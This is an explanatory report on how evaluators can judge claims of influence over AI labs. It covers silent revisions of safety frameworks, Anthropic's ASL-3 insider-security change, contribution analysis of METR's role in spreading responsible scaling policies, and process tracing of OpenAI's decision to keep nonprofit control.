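| Strengthened | 54 | 52% | 30% |
| Added | 151 | 62% | 27% |
| All | 392 | 64% | 30% |

Companies gave some hint of a weakening, enough to meet the lenient standard, about as often as they did of a strengthening, but they were less likely to make clear what had changed, as the strict standard requires. An evaluator who relies on change logs will therefore tend to see strengthenings more clearly than weakenings. For example, a campaign group might correctly report that a lab had adopted the commitment the group asked for, but miss that the lab had loosened two others in the same revision.

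A serious weakness of these figures is that Zhu was the only human who coded the changes. Claude, Anthropic's model, helped with the first round of coding. Zhu, who had written the rules and had a hypothesis to test, then decided the disputed cases. Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty as a check, and they agreed closely with Zhu about which changes were material but less about which were announced. Agreement on whether a change was announced, partly announced or silent was about 0.6 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.667 is the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. The lenient rate is particularly sensitive to such judgments. It was 53% until Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the strict rate moved only from 67% to 64%.

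The rate also depends on how the text is divided, and the strict rate fell to 49% when Zhu counted whole sections instead of single commitments. Zhu had no comparable figures for other industries, so we can't tell whether AI companies are unusually opaque, and Zhu draws no conclusion about their motives. More importantly for an evaluator, these are changes in text, and a lab can weaken a promise while continuing the practice it describes.

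### A security standard that changed eight days before it applied

A change can be hard to interpret even when the lab announces it. The ASL-3 security standard sets out the kinds of thief, including employees, that Anthropic must be able to keep away from its model weights. In the version of the policy that took effect on 31 March 2025, Anthropic promised controls against "most insider risk" and made an exception in a footnote for "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May, it rewrote the footnote to exclude all "sophisticated" insiders as well as any working for a state. On 22 May, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3.

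The new footnote defines "sophisticated" by access rather than skill, the word's usual meaning, so it covers any insider who has access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. An ordinary engineer with the right permissions therefore fell outside the standard. Anthropic did not say how many employees met this definition or which systems counted, so outsiders could not judge the size of the change.

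Anthropic published a redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked, and called the revision "minor" in its version history. It argued that the main danger at this level was that the model would help amateurs make weapons, which would require many people to have access to an unguarded copy. It thought people were more likely to get that access through a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that defeats the safeguards, than through theft. It added that few employees were capable of stealing the weights. Critics replied that someone might steal a valuable model for other reasons, after which it could spread widely. They also pointed out that criminal hackers, whom the standard still covered, often break in by taking over an employee's account.

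The critics also inferred from the timing that Anthropic's security may have met only the new standard, since the company would have had little reason to lower the standard a week before the release if it already met the March one. In that case, Anthropic may have been breaking its own policy from the day it concluded that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3, and the breach would have ended on 14 May.

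They also allowed for innocent explanations. Anthropic might have met the March standard with temporary measures, which its policy permitted if they gave the same level of assurance, but which were too expensive to keep. A late security review might have found a gap, which the company then covered with temporary measures until it revised the policy. Anthropic might have reached its conclusion about Opus 4 only after 14 May, although that would have left barely a week before the release. Or it might have come to understand the risk better as the decision approached, and honestly judged that the old standard was too strict.

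The timing gives the critics' explanation modest support, because a company about to miss its own standard would have a strong motive to change it then. But Anthropic had been preparing to meet the standard, and that work could just as easily have exposed an unnecessary requirement as a gap in its defences. To decide between the explanations, an outsider would need two facts that Anthropic has not published: when it concluded that it could not rule out ASL-3, and which controls it had in place on 13 May.

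It is also unclear whether protection against insiders got worse in practice. Anthropic lists the rule requiring a second person's approval among its main ASL-3 improvements, and that rule applies to the same employees whom the new footnote excludes. The company may have weakened a commitment while strengthening a safeguard against the same risk. Anyone who claimed to have persuaded Anthropic to adopt ASL-3 would have to specify whether they meant the March or the May standard, and its text or the controls.

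### What an evaluator should archive

The evaluator should start saving documents before the outside party acts, because it may be impossible to reconstruct a baseline later. For each version of a framework, the evaluator should keep the file itself, its web address, the download date and a hash (a short code computed from the file, which changes if anyone alters even one character). A version number is not enough, because Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced with altered text under the same web address or version label. Most of the edits were trivial, but in one, Meta narrowed its whole framework so that it no longer covered models that only matched the most capable ones.

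The evaluator should also save every explanation the lab gives, because explanations of the same revision can differ. Anthropic had promised to define the next level of protections, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the company's main version history did not flag that it had dropped this promise, although a redline linked from the same page discussed it. A critic who had saved only that page would have concluded that Anthropic had not disclosed the change.

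The archive should also include related documents, because a commitment that disappears from a framework may have moved elsewhere. In 2026 Anthropic moved its commitments on security audits into a separate compliance document. It later withdrew three earlier versions of that document from its website, so readers cannot check the company's published list of changes against the old text.

To tell whether a safeguard works, an evaluator needs the lab's reports on its safeguards, the test results it publishes with each model, any audit certificates, and the dates when it released models or switched protections on or off. If the lab's terms allow it, the evaluator can also run a fixed set of test requests before and after the supposed change. Both runs should use the same model if possible, because a new model may refuse more requests for reasons unrelated to the safeguard.

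The evaluator should record searches that found nothing, with the place and date of each search, and should ask the lab directly whether it has the practice. If the lab says it does not, the evaluator has a real baseline. If the lab declines to answer, the evaluator should record "unknown" rather than "no".

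## How does contribution analysis test a claim of influence?

Contribution analysis sets out the steps by which an action was supposed to produce a result, then checks whether each step happened and what else could explain the result. John Mayne, a Canadian evaluator who had worked in the national audit office, developed the method for public programmes that nobody could test by experiment. BetterEvaluation's *Contribution analysis* lists advocacy campaigns among the things the method can assess.

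*Contribution Analysis* (Mayne, 2008) gives four conditions for a credible claim. The programme must have a plausible theory of change, meaning a stated chain of steps that is supposed to lead to the result. Its staff must have carried out the planned activities. Evidence must confirm that the expected chain of results occurred. The evaluator must have examined other influences and either shown that they made no significant contribution or acknowledged what they contributed. If all four hold, Mayne considers it reasonable to conclude that the programme made a difference.

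### How the method developed

Mayne first described contribution analysis in 1999, as a way for managers to get more out of data they already collected. Dybdal, Nielsen and Lemire (2011), in *Contribution Analysis Applied*, trace how he came to claim more for the method. He set out nine elements in 1999 and revised them into six steps in 2001. In both versions he accepted that experiments were the best way to establish attribution, and he aimed only to show a "plausible association". By 2011 he argued that other approaches could also support causal claims, and he recommended contribution analysis for complex programmes where nobody can establish what would have happened otherwise.

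*Taking Stock of Contribution Analysis* (Nielsen and Lemire, 2026) reviews 53 publications on the method. It finds that Mayne drew on several accounts of causation and ended with a view close to Mackie's INUS condition.

Mayne's *Revisiting Contribution Analysis* (2019) restated the method in reply to its reviewers. He argued that a credible claim needs a causal narrative, that a robust theory of change guards against bias, and that what the people involved think about who contributed is not central. He also argued that external causes play only a limited role in reaching a conclusion.

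That last point is hard to reconcile with his fourth condition. It makes sense for causes that worked with the programme, but not for a cause that would have produced the same result alone. Nielsen and Lemire advise evaluators to distinguish these two kinds of cause, and the distinction matters a great deal when evaluating influence on AI labs.

Evaluators still disagree about what contribution analysis involves. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *What Does Quality Contribution Analysis Look Like in Practice* mentions an internal review that found the group's evaluators underused the method or used it inconsistently. Ton, Delahais and colleagues (2026) responded with *Quality Guidance for Contribution Analysis in Practice*, which keeps Mayne's six steps but has evaluators repeat them as evidence comes in.

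### Stating the question

The spread of safety frameworks is a good case to try the method on because their first promoters, who called them responsible scaling policies, said in advance what they hoped to achieve. In 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, worked with Holden Karnofsky to develop the idea and pitch it to AI companies. Anthropic adopted the first such policy in September 2023. OpenAI published its version, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

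Karnofsky is both a main witness and an interested party. He co-founded Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, and once sat on OpenAI's board. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder. About a year after Anthropic adopted its policy, he began spending much of his time advising the company on it, and in January 2025 he joined the staff. GovAI reports that he led the development of the 2026 version. So he promoted the idea as an outsider but assessed its results as an insider, when his reputation and his family's finances both depended on Anthropic.

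Mayne's first step is to state the causal question, decide how much confidence the answer needs, and ask whether a programme of this size could plausibly have had the effect. He warns that the question "to what extent did the programme cause the outcome?" may have no answer. Evaluators can usually answer a more modest question, such as whether it is reasonable to conclude that the programme made a difference.

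The modest question here is whether METR and Karnofsky made a difference to whether labs adopted safety frameworks and, through those frameworks, to the labs' safeguards. A few people could plausibly persuade a lab to write a policy, since a policy is easy to write and the lab controls the wording. They could less plausibly make a lab give up a profitable release.

### Drawing the theory of change

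The second step is to set out the theory of change, with the assumptions behind each link and the risks to them. Anthropic published its own theory in February 2026, and Karnofsky described similar goals for the work he did with METR. Combining the two gives five links.

| Link | What has to be true | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Karnofsky persuade Anthropic to adopt a policy | The idea reached Anthropic before it decided | Anthropic was already planning such a policy |
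| The policy leads Anthropic to build stronger safeguards | Staff treat the safeguards as a requirement for release | Fear of lawsuits, or concern among staff |
| Other labs adopt similar policies | They knew of the idea and wanted to match Anthropic | Government requests, or the labs' own plans |
| Legislators require such policies | Lawmakers prefer to require what labs already do | Lawmakers wanted safety documents anyway |
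| Crossing a capability threshold persuades other labs and governments to act | Tests show clearly when a model has crossed it | A visible accident or attack |

Mayne distinguishes between results a programme controls, results it influences directly, and results it influences only through other people. METR controlled what it proposed and could influence Anthropic directly, but it reached other labs and legislators partly through Anthropic's example. The evidence is therefore likely to be weaker for the links further down the table.

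In some fields an evaluator can skip testing the later links. In Mayne's example, the evaluator of a vaccination programme needs to show only that the programme gave the vaccinations, because earlier research has established that vaccination produces immunity. No comparable research shows that a lab with a safety framework behaves more safely, so an evaluator has to test that link directly.

### Did the policy change Anthropic?

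The third step is to gather existing evidence on the results, the assumptions and the other influences. There is good evidence that METR influenced Anthropic's policy. When Anthropic announced the policy in September 2023, it credited METR with originating the framework that inspired its own. A company has little reason to credit others for a policy it is proud of. METR published its general description of the idea a week after the announcement, so it must have persuaded Anthropic in private.

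This evidence better supports METR's influence on the form of Anthropic's policy than its influence on whether Anthropic had one. Without METR, the company's leaders might still have written a different policy, or written one later, because they already worried about catastrophic risk.

In its February 2026 self-assessment, Anthropic counts the effect on its own safeguards as a success. It says it developed increasingly accurate classifiers to comply with its ASL-3 standard, and that the standard as a whole proved feasible. Karnofsky makes a stronger claim. He believes Anthropic's models would be less resistant to jailbreaks, for the uses the classifiers target, without "something very much like" the policy.

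He supports this claim by describing in detail how the policy worked inside the company. Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the policy pressed them to make models resistant to jailbreaks. Other departments then had to build the classifiers into Anthropic's products, keep them cheap to run, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who should be exempt, and make sure that resellers of the models used the classifiers too. Many of these people had other priorities and their own views about what was dangerous. The policy gave them a common goal that management had endorsed, and a senior official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, met regularly with the departments to coordinate the work.

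Anthropic built its strongest defences against the uses the policy covered, as we would expect if the policy drove the work. However, chemical and biological weapons are also among the most dangerous uses, so a lab without a policy might have started with them too. Anthropic says that some other companies have since built similar classifiers. If any of them did so without a comparable commitment in place, that would count against Karnofsky's claim.

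Karnofsky's willingness to criticise the old policy makes him only somewhat more credible. He is unsure whether the jailbreak work was worth the effort, and he worries that the policy drew attention to a few prominent security measures, such as limits on how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems, and away from many smaller improvements. But he was defending a new version that he had spent a year promoting, and both his praise for the old policy's power to motivate staff and his criticism of its rigidity supported his choices about what to keep and what to remove.

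His claim is also about the policy, not METR. To credit METR with the jailbreak protections, an evaluator has to show that METR influenced the features of the policy that motivated the staff.

### Why did other labs follow?

Anthropic's evidence that it encouraged other labs is how soon they followed. OpenAI took three months and Google DeepMind took eight, but governments were pressing for the same thing during that time.

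Before its November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, the British government asked leading labs to publish their safety policies. In late October, OpenAI announced that it was developing a "Risk-Informed Development Policy". The framework it published in December could therefore have been a response to Anthropic, to the British government or to both.

The labs also had plans of their own. In May 2023, researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and other organisations jointly proposed that developers test models for dangerous capabilities and use the results to decide about training and release. In July, all three companies promised the White House they would do such testing. A framework for acting on the test results was a natural next step, and OpenAI might have taken it on its own.

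Ton, Mayne and colleagues (2019) point out in *Contribution Analysis and Estimating the Size of Effects* that dates can also eliminate rival explanations. For example, the commitments that sixteen companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 cannot explain OpenAI's framework, which came out five months earlier. Google DeepMind's framework is harder to judge because it came out only a few days before the summit. Companies would have discussed the commitments beforehand, and a lab can act on a promise it expects to make. An evaluator should therefore use the date on which a lab learned of a demand, not the date of the public announcement.

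The Seoul summit is a much better explanation for the frameworks of the other nine companies among the twelve that METR counted. All nine published after the summit, many of them around the February 2025 deadline. GovAI says that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, which would mean that Anthropic and METR influenced the content even where governments determined the timing. Similar wording is weak evidence of copying, though, because the Seoul commitments included setting risk thresholds and safeguards to match them.

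The governments' requests may also have been part of METR's influence. In its guidance for Bletchley, the British government asked labs about "responsible capability scaling", a phrase very close to METR's and Anthropic's term. If officials took the idea from METR or Anthropic, their request helped spread it, and treating the request only as a rival explanation would understate METR's contribution. But if officials arrived at the idea independently, their request could have led to the same frameworks without METR.

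### Laws and agreement about risk

California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act all require developers of advanced AI to have frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic says the principles behind companies' voluntary policies "helped to inform" such rules, and GovAI describes the voluntary frameworks as a foundation for them. This influence is plausible. Karnofsky reports from policy discussions that officials care a great deal about whether a practice is feasible without slowing the industry, and find it much easier to require something companies already do. He acknowledges that no government has come close to requiring ambitious safeguards, or a pause under specified conditions.

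The laws also change the counterfactual, because a lab that is legally required to publish a framework would need one even if METR and Anthropic had no further influence. Their contribution may then be that they led labs to introduce frameworks sooner and helped shape the laws. How the laws have affected labs' behaviour is a separate question.

The last link mostly failed. Anthropic had hoped to use evidence that a model had crossed a threshold to persuade other labs and governments to act. Instead its models entered what it calls a "zone of ambiguity", where they passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing the tests did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models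 are available by the time they finish. The assumption that tests would clearly show when a model had crossed a threshold was therefore wrong. Anthropic adds that the political climate had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, so clearer evidence might not have been enough either.

### Assembling and revising the claim

In the fourth step, the evaluator assembles the evidence into what Mayne calls a contribution story and looks for its weak points. On this evidence, METR and Karnofsky helped give the labs a template. Anthropic adopted it early and, probably because of it, built stronger defences against a narrow set of misuses. The template then spread, and after the first few months much of the pressure came from governments. The story is weakest on OpenAI's decision, because the timing fits every explanation.

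The fifth step is to look for new evidence where the story is weak. An evaluator would want OpenAI's drafts from the summer and autumn of 2023, the dates METR briefed each lab, and the British government's letters. If OpenAI had a draft with capability thresholds in August, Anthropic's announcement in September did not prompt it, although private conversations with METR still might have. If the first draft dates from October and discusses Anthropic's policy, the case for Anthropic's influence is much stronger. Former employees could help with the dates even if the drafts stay secret.

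The sixth step is to revise the story, as Karnofsky has publicly done with his own. He used to think companies would compete over the text of their policies, and that the text would then improve their behaviour. He now thinks that companies adopt policies, employees who believe in them do good work at some of those companies, and the other companies feel pressure to match the parts of that work they can see. If he is right, the same document could change a lot at one lab and almost nothing at another. A campaign group that had persuaded a lab to publish a framework would then have to find out whether anyone there had the authority and the desire to carry it out.

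### What the end of the pause commitment shows

Anthropic had described its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Many readers took this to mean that it would pause if it could not make a model safe enough. Version 3.0 removed that implication in February 2026. It also turned some of the strictest future safeguards, including protecting model weights from hackers working for governments, into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic committed to maintaining its existing ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors did.

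The commitment to pause always had exceptions. According to GovAI, the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor had reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous capability without equivalent protection. Karnofsky says that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of his work with METR, and that METR's original description allowed for a similar exception. GovAI had already thought a pause unlikely.

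Even so, the removal limits what anyone can claim for the policy. There is good evidence that the policy could redirect engineers' work, but none that it could make Anthropic give up its competitive position. Anthropic accepted safeguards whose cost it calls reasonable, but dropped the implied promise to stop before it had to decide whether to honor it. Its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to meet the corresponding security requirements in that time without pausing or nearly pausing.

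The old commitment did constrain Anthropic to some degree. Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025 and needed a year to bring it about, which suggests that Anthropic could not rewrite its policy whenever it liked. But the constraint was partly harmful. He says he felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the dangerous capabilities, because the opposite conclusion could have forced Anthropic to stop. He does not think this pressure led the company to make unreasonable judgments. An evaluator who counted the commitment's strictness as a success would have missed the incentive it created to underestimate risk.

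One of the people who had promoted the original idea from outside the lab led the revision from inside it, so the lab was not simply rejecting outside influence. Karnofsky argues that the threat of a pause never motivated most staff, who responded to a public goal that management supported and to the embarrassment of missing it. The new policy tests this argument because it replaces the threat with published goals that Anthropic does not treat as hard commitments. Karnofsky was probably right if Anthropic pursues these goals as hard as it pursued ASL-3, but the threat mattered more than he thought if Anthropic lets them slip when they become difficult to meet.

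### A scorecard that too few people noticed

AI Lab Watch, a website that Zach Stein-Perlman launched in 2024, scored AI labs on their safety practices. A public scorecard can change a lab only if people whose opinion matters to the lab pay attention to the scores. Stein-Perlman reported that the site was getting too little attention for its plan to work.

The site met Mayne's condition that the activities take place, since the scores were public, but the next step in the causal chain did not happen. An evaluator therefore does not need to investigate any lab's decisions to reject the claim that public attention to AI Lab Watch changed the labs. That claim would fail even if a lab had later adopted every practice on the scorecard. Stein-Perlman's report is also credible because the author was admitting something against their own interest.

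The same thing happened to two European Commission programmes described in *Contribution Analysis*, a guide by TASO, a British centre for evidence on higher education. The programmes paid for citizens' debates about the future of the European Union, and most participants were enthusiastic. But the debates did not get mass media coverage, so they had no influence on public opinion.

A failed step in a theory of change rules out only that route of influence. A single safety researcher at a lab might still have read AI Lab Watch and used it to win an argument with a manager. Claiming that influence would require a separate theory of change and evidence from the people involved. METR's proposal depended less on a large audience, since persuading a few people at Anthropic was enough to get the first policy adopted.

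### Criticisms and replies

Critics worry that contribution analysis invites confirmation bias, because the evaluator starts from the programme's own account of how it works and then collects evidence for each link. That is a real risk here because most of the evidence about safeguards comes from Anthropic and Karnofsky. Mayne responded by requiring a robust theory of change, and he eventually listed twelve criteria, including that the theory be plausible, explicit, logically coherent and measurable. Evaluators can use these criteria to identify vague theories, but a theory can meet all of them and still be false.

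In *CDI@10*, published by the Institute of Development Studies in Britain, Giel Ton advises evaluators to review the existing evidence and then concentrate on the links in the causal chain that a critical insider or a sceptical outsider would be most likely to challenge. In this case, they would spend little time on whether METR influenced Anthropic's policy and much more on why OpenAI followed. The World Bank group recommends explaining how the change came about before asking what the programme contributed. An evaluator would then start with OpenAI's decision and work backwards, rather than start with METR's proposal and look for its effects.

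Contribution analysis also lets evaluators revise the theory as they learn. This can introduce another bias, because a theory adjusted to fit the evidence will naturally fit it. Evaluators can limit the problem by keeping dated versions of the theory and testing each revision against evidence they had not seen when they made it. They also need some independence. In the European case, the programme's managers strongly challenged a negative draft, and the evaluators had to find more evidence for several findings or reword them.

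Another criticism is that the method treats rival explanations too lightly. Ton, Mayne and colleagues concede that evaluators often cannot spend as much time on each rival explanation as on the programme itself. They suggest listing the main rivals at the start and planning how to collect evidence on each. That helps, but evaluators may not be able to get the evidence. METR has a strong incentive to document its conversations with labs, while the records that would show the British government's influence on OpenAI belong to the government and OpenAI. If an evaluator finds more evidence for METR's influence, the reason may only be that METR kept better public records.

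The method also doesn't measure the size of an effect. In *Assessing the Relative Importance of Causal Factors*, Mayne accepted this and thought the question of which cause mattered most probably had no numerical answer. He suggested comparing causes by how much influence people think each had, the role each played, the money spent on each or the obstacles each had to overcome. These comparisons can rank causes differently. METR's contribution would look tiny beside an international summit if we judged by money, but large if we judged by who supplied the idea. Neither comparison shows how many months earlier OpenAI adopted its framework because of METR, which may be what a funder most wants to know.

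Thorough work is also expensive. Nielsen and Lemire quote two experienced practitioners, Thomas Delahais and Jacques Toulemonde, who could not promise a rigorous analysis of "more than a few causal issues" in one evaluation. A funder with a limited budget would probably learn more from a close study of OpenAI's decision than from a brief look at all twelve frameworks.

Finally, the six steps do not specify how strong a piece of evidence has to be. Anthropic's acknowledgement of METR and the timing of OpenAI's framework both support the claim of influence, but the acknowledgement is much stronger evidence, because Anthropic would be unlikely to acknowledge METR if METR had played no part. The timing would be unsurprising even if OpenAI had ignored METR and Anthropic. TASO recounts that in 2014 Mayne and Barbara Befani, another evaluator, proposed to fill this gap by borrowing tests from process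 tracing.

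## How does process tracing weigh the evidence about one decision?

Process tracing is a method for working out what caused a single event. The investigator states the rival explanations, writes down what traces each would have left if true, and then looks for those traces. Social scientists use it to explain things that happened only once, such as the French Revolution, so it also suits a single decision by a lab.

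### Turning explanations into traces

TASO's *Process Tracing* takes its seven steps from two political scientists, Ricks and Liu. The investigator lists the hypotheses, puts the events on a timeline, and diagrams the choices that led to the outcome. The investigator then asks, for each choice, what else people could have done and what would have followed. Ricks and Liu want these five steps finished before anyone collects evidence. The last two steps are to search for evidence on the main hypothesis and then on each rival.

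Confirmation bias is as much a danger in process tracing as in contribution analysis, so TASO advises investigators to be equally tough on every explanation. They don't need to spend equal time on each, because one decisive failure is enough to drop an explanation.

*Process-Tracing Methods in Program Evaluation* (Beach and Raimondo, 2025) recommends breaking the story into episodes that specify who did what, and why the next person responded. This gives an investigator specific evidence to look for, which a vague claim such as "the regulator influenced the lab" does not. For example, the explanation might be that the regulator's lawyers threatened to sue because the lab's plan broke charity law, and the directors dropped the plan because a lawsuit would have delayed a funding round. If that is true, the investigator should find evidence of a warning, then a board discussion, then a change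 of plan.

### Four tests

For each possible trace, the investigator has to judge how likely it is to exist if the explanation is true and how likely if the explanation is false. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera used this distinction to define four tests. Suppose a campaigner claims that a letter persuaded a lab to postpone a release.

A hoop test looks for a trace that must exist if the claim is true but could easily exist even if it is false. For example, if the letter changed the lab's decision, it must have reached the lab before the decision. A later arrival would disprove the claim, but an earlier one would be consistent with many other claims too.

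A smoking gun test uses a trace that would rarely exist unless the claim were true, such as an email in which the chief executive tells a colleague that the letter was the reason for the delay. Finding the email almost proves the claim, but its absence is only weak evidence against it, because executives seldom write such emails.

A straw in the wind is weak evidence for or against a claim. For example, the lab's announcement might repeat a phrase from the letter. This would slightly support the campaigner's claim, but the lab could have picked up the phrase elsewhere. A doubly decisive test can either prove the claim or rule it out, depending on the result. A complete recording of the meeting at which the lab decided might do this, but such evidence is rare.

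The likelihood ratio puts all four tests on one scale. If H is the explanation and E is the trace, then finding E has a likelihood ratio of

P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

and failing to find it has a ratio of

[1 − P(E | H)] / [1 − P(E | not H)].

A ratio above 1 favours the explanation, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 does neither. The probabilities in the table are invented.

| Test | Chance of the trace if H is true | Chance if H is false | Ratio if found | Ratio if not found |
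|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Hoop | 95% | 50% | 1.9 | 0.10 |
| Smoking gun | 30% | 2% | 15 | 0.71 |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 2% | 48 | 0.05 |

Mahoney (2012), in *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences*, argues that passing a hoop test can be good evidence if the trace is rare. One of his examples is the theory that women have unusually high status in the Indian state of Kerala. If they do, they should have relatively high rates of literacy and survival. Few Indian states did well on these measures, so Kerala's success is substantial evidence for the theory. In the table, lowering the 50% for the hoop test to 10% would raise the ratio for passing it from 1.9 to 9.5. By the same logic, failing a smoking gun test matters more if the trace is usually easy to find. If the lab's executives routinely explained their decisions by email,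 finding no email about the letter would count heavily against the campaigner.

Mahoney adds that several weak tests can together make a strong case, because a false explanation is unlikely to keep passing by luck. Five independent straw-in-the-wind tests with a ratio of 1.5 each have a combined ratio of 7.6, half that of the smoking gun in the table.

Mahoney suggests looking for an intermediate step in order to show that one event caused another rather than merely preceding it. If the lab could not have postponed the release without a board vote, and the board would not have voted without the letter, then the letter was necessary for the postponement. A link between events close together in time is usually easier to establish than one across several months.

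### Early uses on campaigns and policy

*Straws-in-the-wind, Hoops and Smoking Guns* (Punton and Welle, 2015) describes two early applications of process tracing in international development. In one, evaluators examined what Oxfam Great Britain had contributed to progress towards universal health care in Ghana. The other examined whether an index of governments' commitment to reducing hunger had affected policy in Tanzania. The Oxfam evaluators had only one Ghanaian government to study, so they could not compare similar governments with and without Oxfam's campaign and had to rely on evidence about how this one had responded.

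TASO describes a French case in more detail. Between 2012 and 2017 the French government launched eighty evaluations of its own policies. Delahais and Lacouette-Fougère chose eight of the best and investigated whether those evaluations had changed the policies they examined. They interviewed between 5 and 13 people for each case and devised ten tests to judge whether an evaluation's contribution was possible, whether it was probable and how intense it was. They included intensity to avoid giving too much importance to real but marginal contributions. An investigator needs to make the same distinction when a lab announces a concession.

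### OpenAI's decision to keep its nonprofit in control

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm, which the nonprofit controlled, and capped investors' returns. In December 2024 it announced that the nonprofit would give up control and keep a minority stake (ProMarket, 2025). On 5 May 2025 it reversed that part of the plan, so the nonprofit would stay in control. The for-profit arm would still drop the caps on returns, and it would become a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' interests.

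This decision bears on safety because it affects who can overrule OpenAI's managers when they want to release a model. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the terms for the restructuring that OpenAI agreed with California in October 2025. Under these terms, a safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. The committee has had its authority since September 2024, so the terms preserved an existing safeguard, which works only if the committee is willing to use it.

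Four explanations for the May reversal are worth testing. An investigator would ideally have filled in the last column of this table before looking at the record.

| Explanation | Why OpenAI would have changed its plan | What we should find if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| The attorneys general of California and Delaware forced it | They could try to block the restructuring, and delay would cost OpenAI investment | They were reviewing the plan before May and could extract further terms afterwards |
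| The public campaign and former staff forced it | They could damage OpenAI's reputation or persuade the attorneys general to act | The changes match what the campaigners asked for |
| Elon Musk's lawsuit forced it | A court might block the plan | OpenAI reacted to events in court, in a way that weakened Musk's case |
| OpenAI gave up little and presented it as a concession | It could satisfy investors without removing the nonprofit's control | Investors stayed calm, and they kept what they wanted most |

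These explanations can overlap. The campaigners addressed their letters to the attorneys general, so both groups may have been part of the same causal chain. The claim that OpenAI gave up little is mainly about the size of the change, and even a small concession is usually a response to pressure from someone. The claim competes with the other three explanations only if it means that OpenAI would have left the nonprofit in control without any outside pressure.

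### Evidence that fits every explanation

In its announcement, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the nonprofit would keep control "after hearing from civic leaders" and after "constructive dialogue" with the two attorneys general's offices. OpenAI would probably have thanked the attorneys general if they had forced the change, but it also needed them not to object to the new plan, so it had a reason to thank them whatever had changed its mind. "After" is also weaker than "because". The civic leaders could be the campaigners or the advisers OpenAI had appointed in April. OpenAI did not credit Musk, but it was countersuing him at the time and would hardly have announced that his lawsuit had worked.

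The timing does not help much either. *OpenAI's CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control* (O'Brien and Beaty, 2025) reports that a federal judge had dismissed some of Musk's claims the week before the reversal and sent others to trial. Former employees, academics and charities had written to the attorneys general in April, and California's attorney general was still talking to OpenAI on the day of the announcement. A reversal in early May is about what we would expect from any of these pressures.

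Ten days later, OpenAI's lawyers gave California a longer account in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). They wrote that the board had decided after deliberating, consulting civic leaders and engaging with both attorneys general. This account adds almost nothing as evidence of motive, because it repeats the announcement and was written for a state that could still block the deal.

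The lawyers did reveal that OpenAI's recent investments were "conditioned on near-term structure changes". They were asking California not to stand in the way, so they had reason to stress the harm delay would do, but other reports support the claim. ProMarket cites a New York Times report that SoftBank, the Japanese investment company, could cut its investment from $40 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI did not finish restructuring by the end of the year. (Obsolete gives lower figures, a right to take back $10 billion of $30 billion.) The attorneys general could therefore have hurt OpenAI just by delaying. A judge hearing Musk's case could have done the same, so this fact makes both explanations more plausible but doesn't help us choose between them.

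### Evidence that separates the explanations

The dates of the official reviews rule out the version of the campaigners' story in which the letters of April 2025 started Delaware's review. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) dates the start of that review to 9 October 2024 and gives news of OpenAI's plans as the reason. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described an investigation lasting a year and a half. If he was right, California began in about April 2024. The claim in the headline of Bracy (2026), *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, would therefore need evidence of earlier contact with Bonta's office. The April letters could still have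 strengthened the attorneys general's resolve or given them better arguments.

We can look for that kind of influence by comparing what the campaigners asked for with what OpenAI conceded. Obsolete reports that Not for Private Gain, a group opposed to the restructuring, responded to the May plan by proposing fixes, including a legal guarantee in the company's charter that the mission would come before profit. In May, OpenAI's lawyers had told California that the directors would have to balance the mission against other interests, including those of shareholders. By October, the charter required directors to consider the mission alone, but only on safety and security issues. This partial match moderately favours the view that the campaigners shaped the final terms. However, the attorneys general's lawyers might have thought of the same remedy, and the match does little to explain why OpenAI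 changed course in May.

The October terms are better evidence that the attorneys general had leverage. OpenAI accepted twenty numbered paragraphs of commitments to California, including quarterly meetings with senior staff and 21 days' notice before the nonprofit gives up certain powers. It also agreed to pay for outside experts to help California review such changes. A company that faced no serious threat would have been less likely to accept these terms. The Delaware Department of Justice also claims that OpenAI's reversal in May followed "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. Both officials are elected and benefit from appearing effective, so that claim deserves less weight than the terms.

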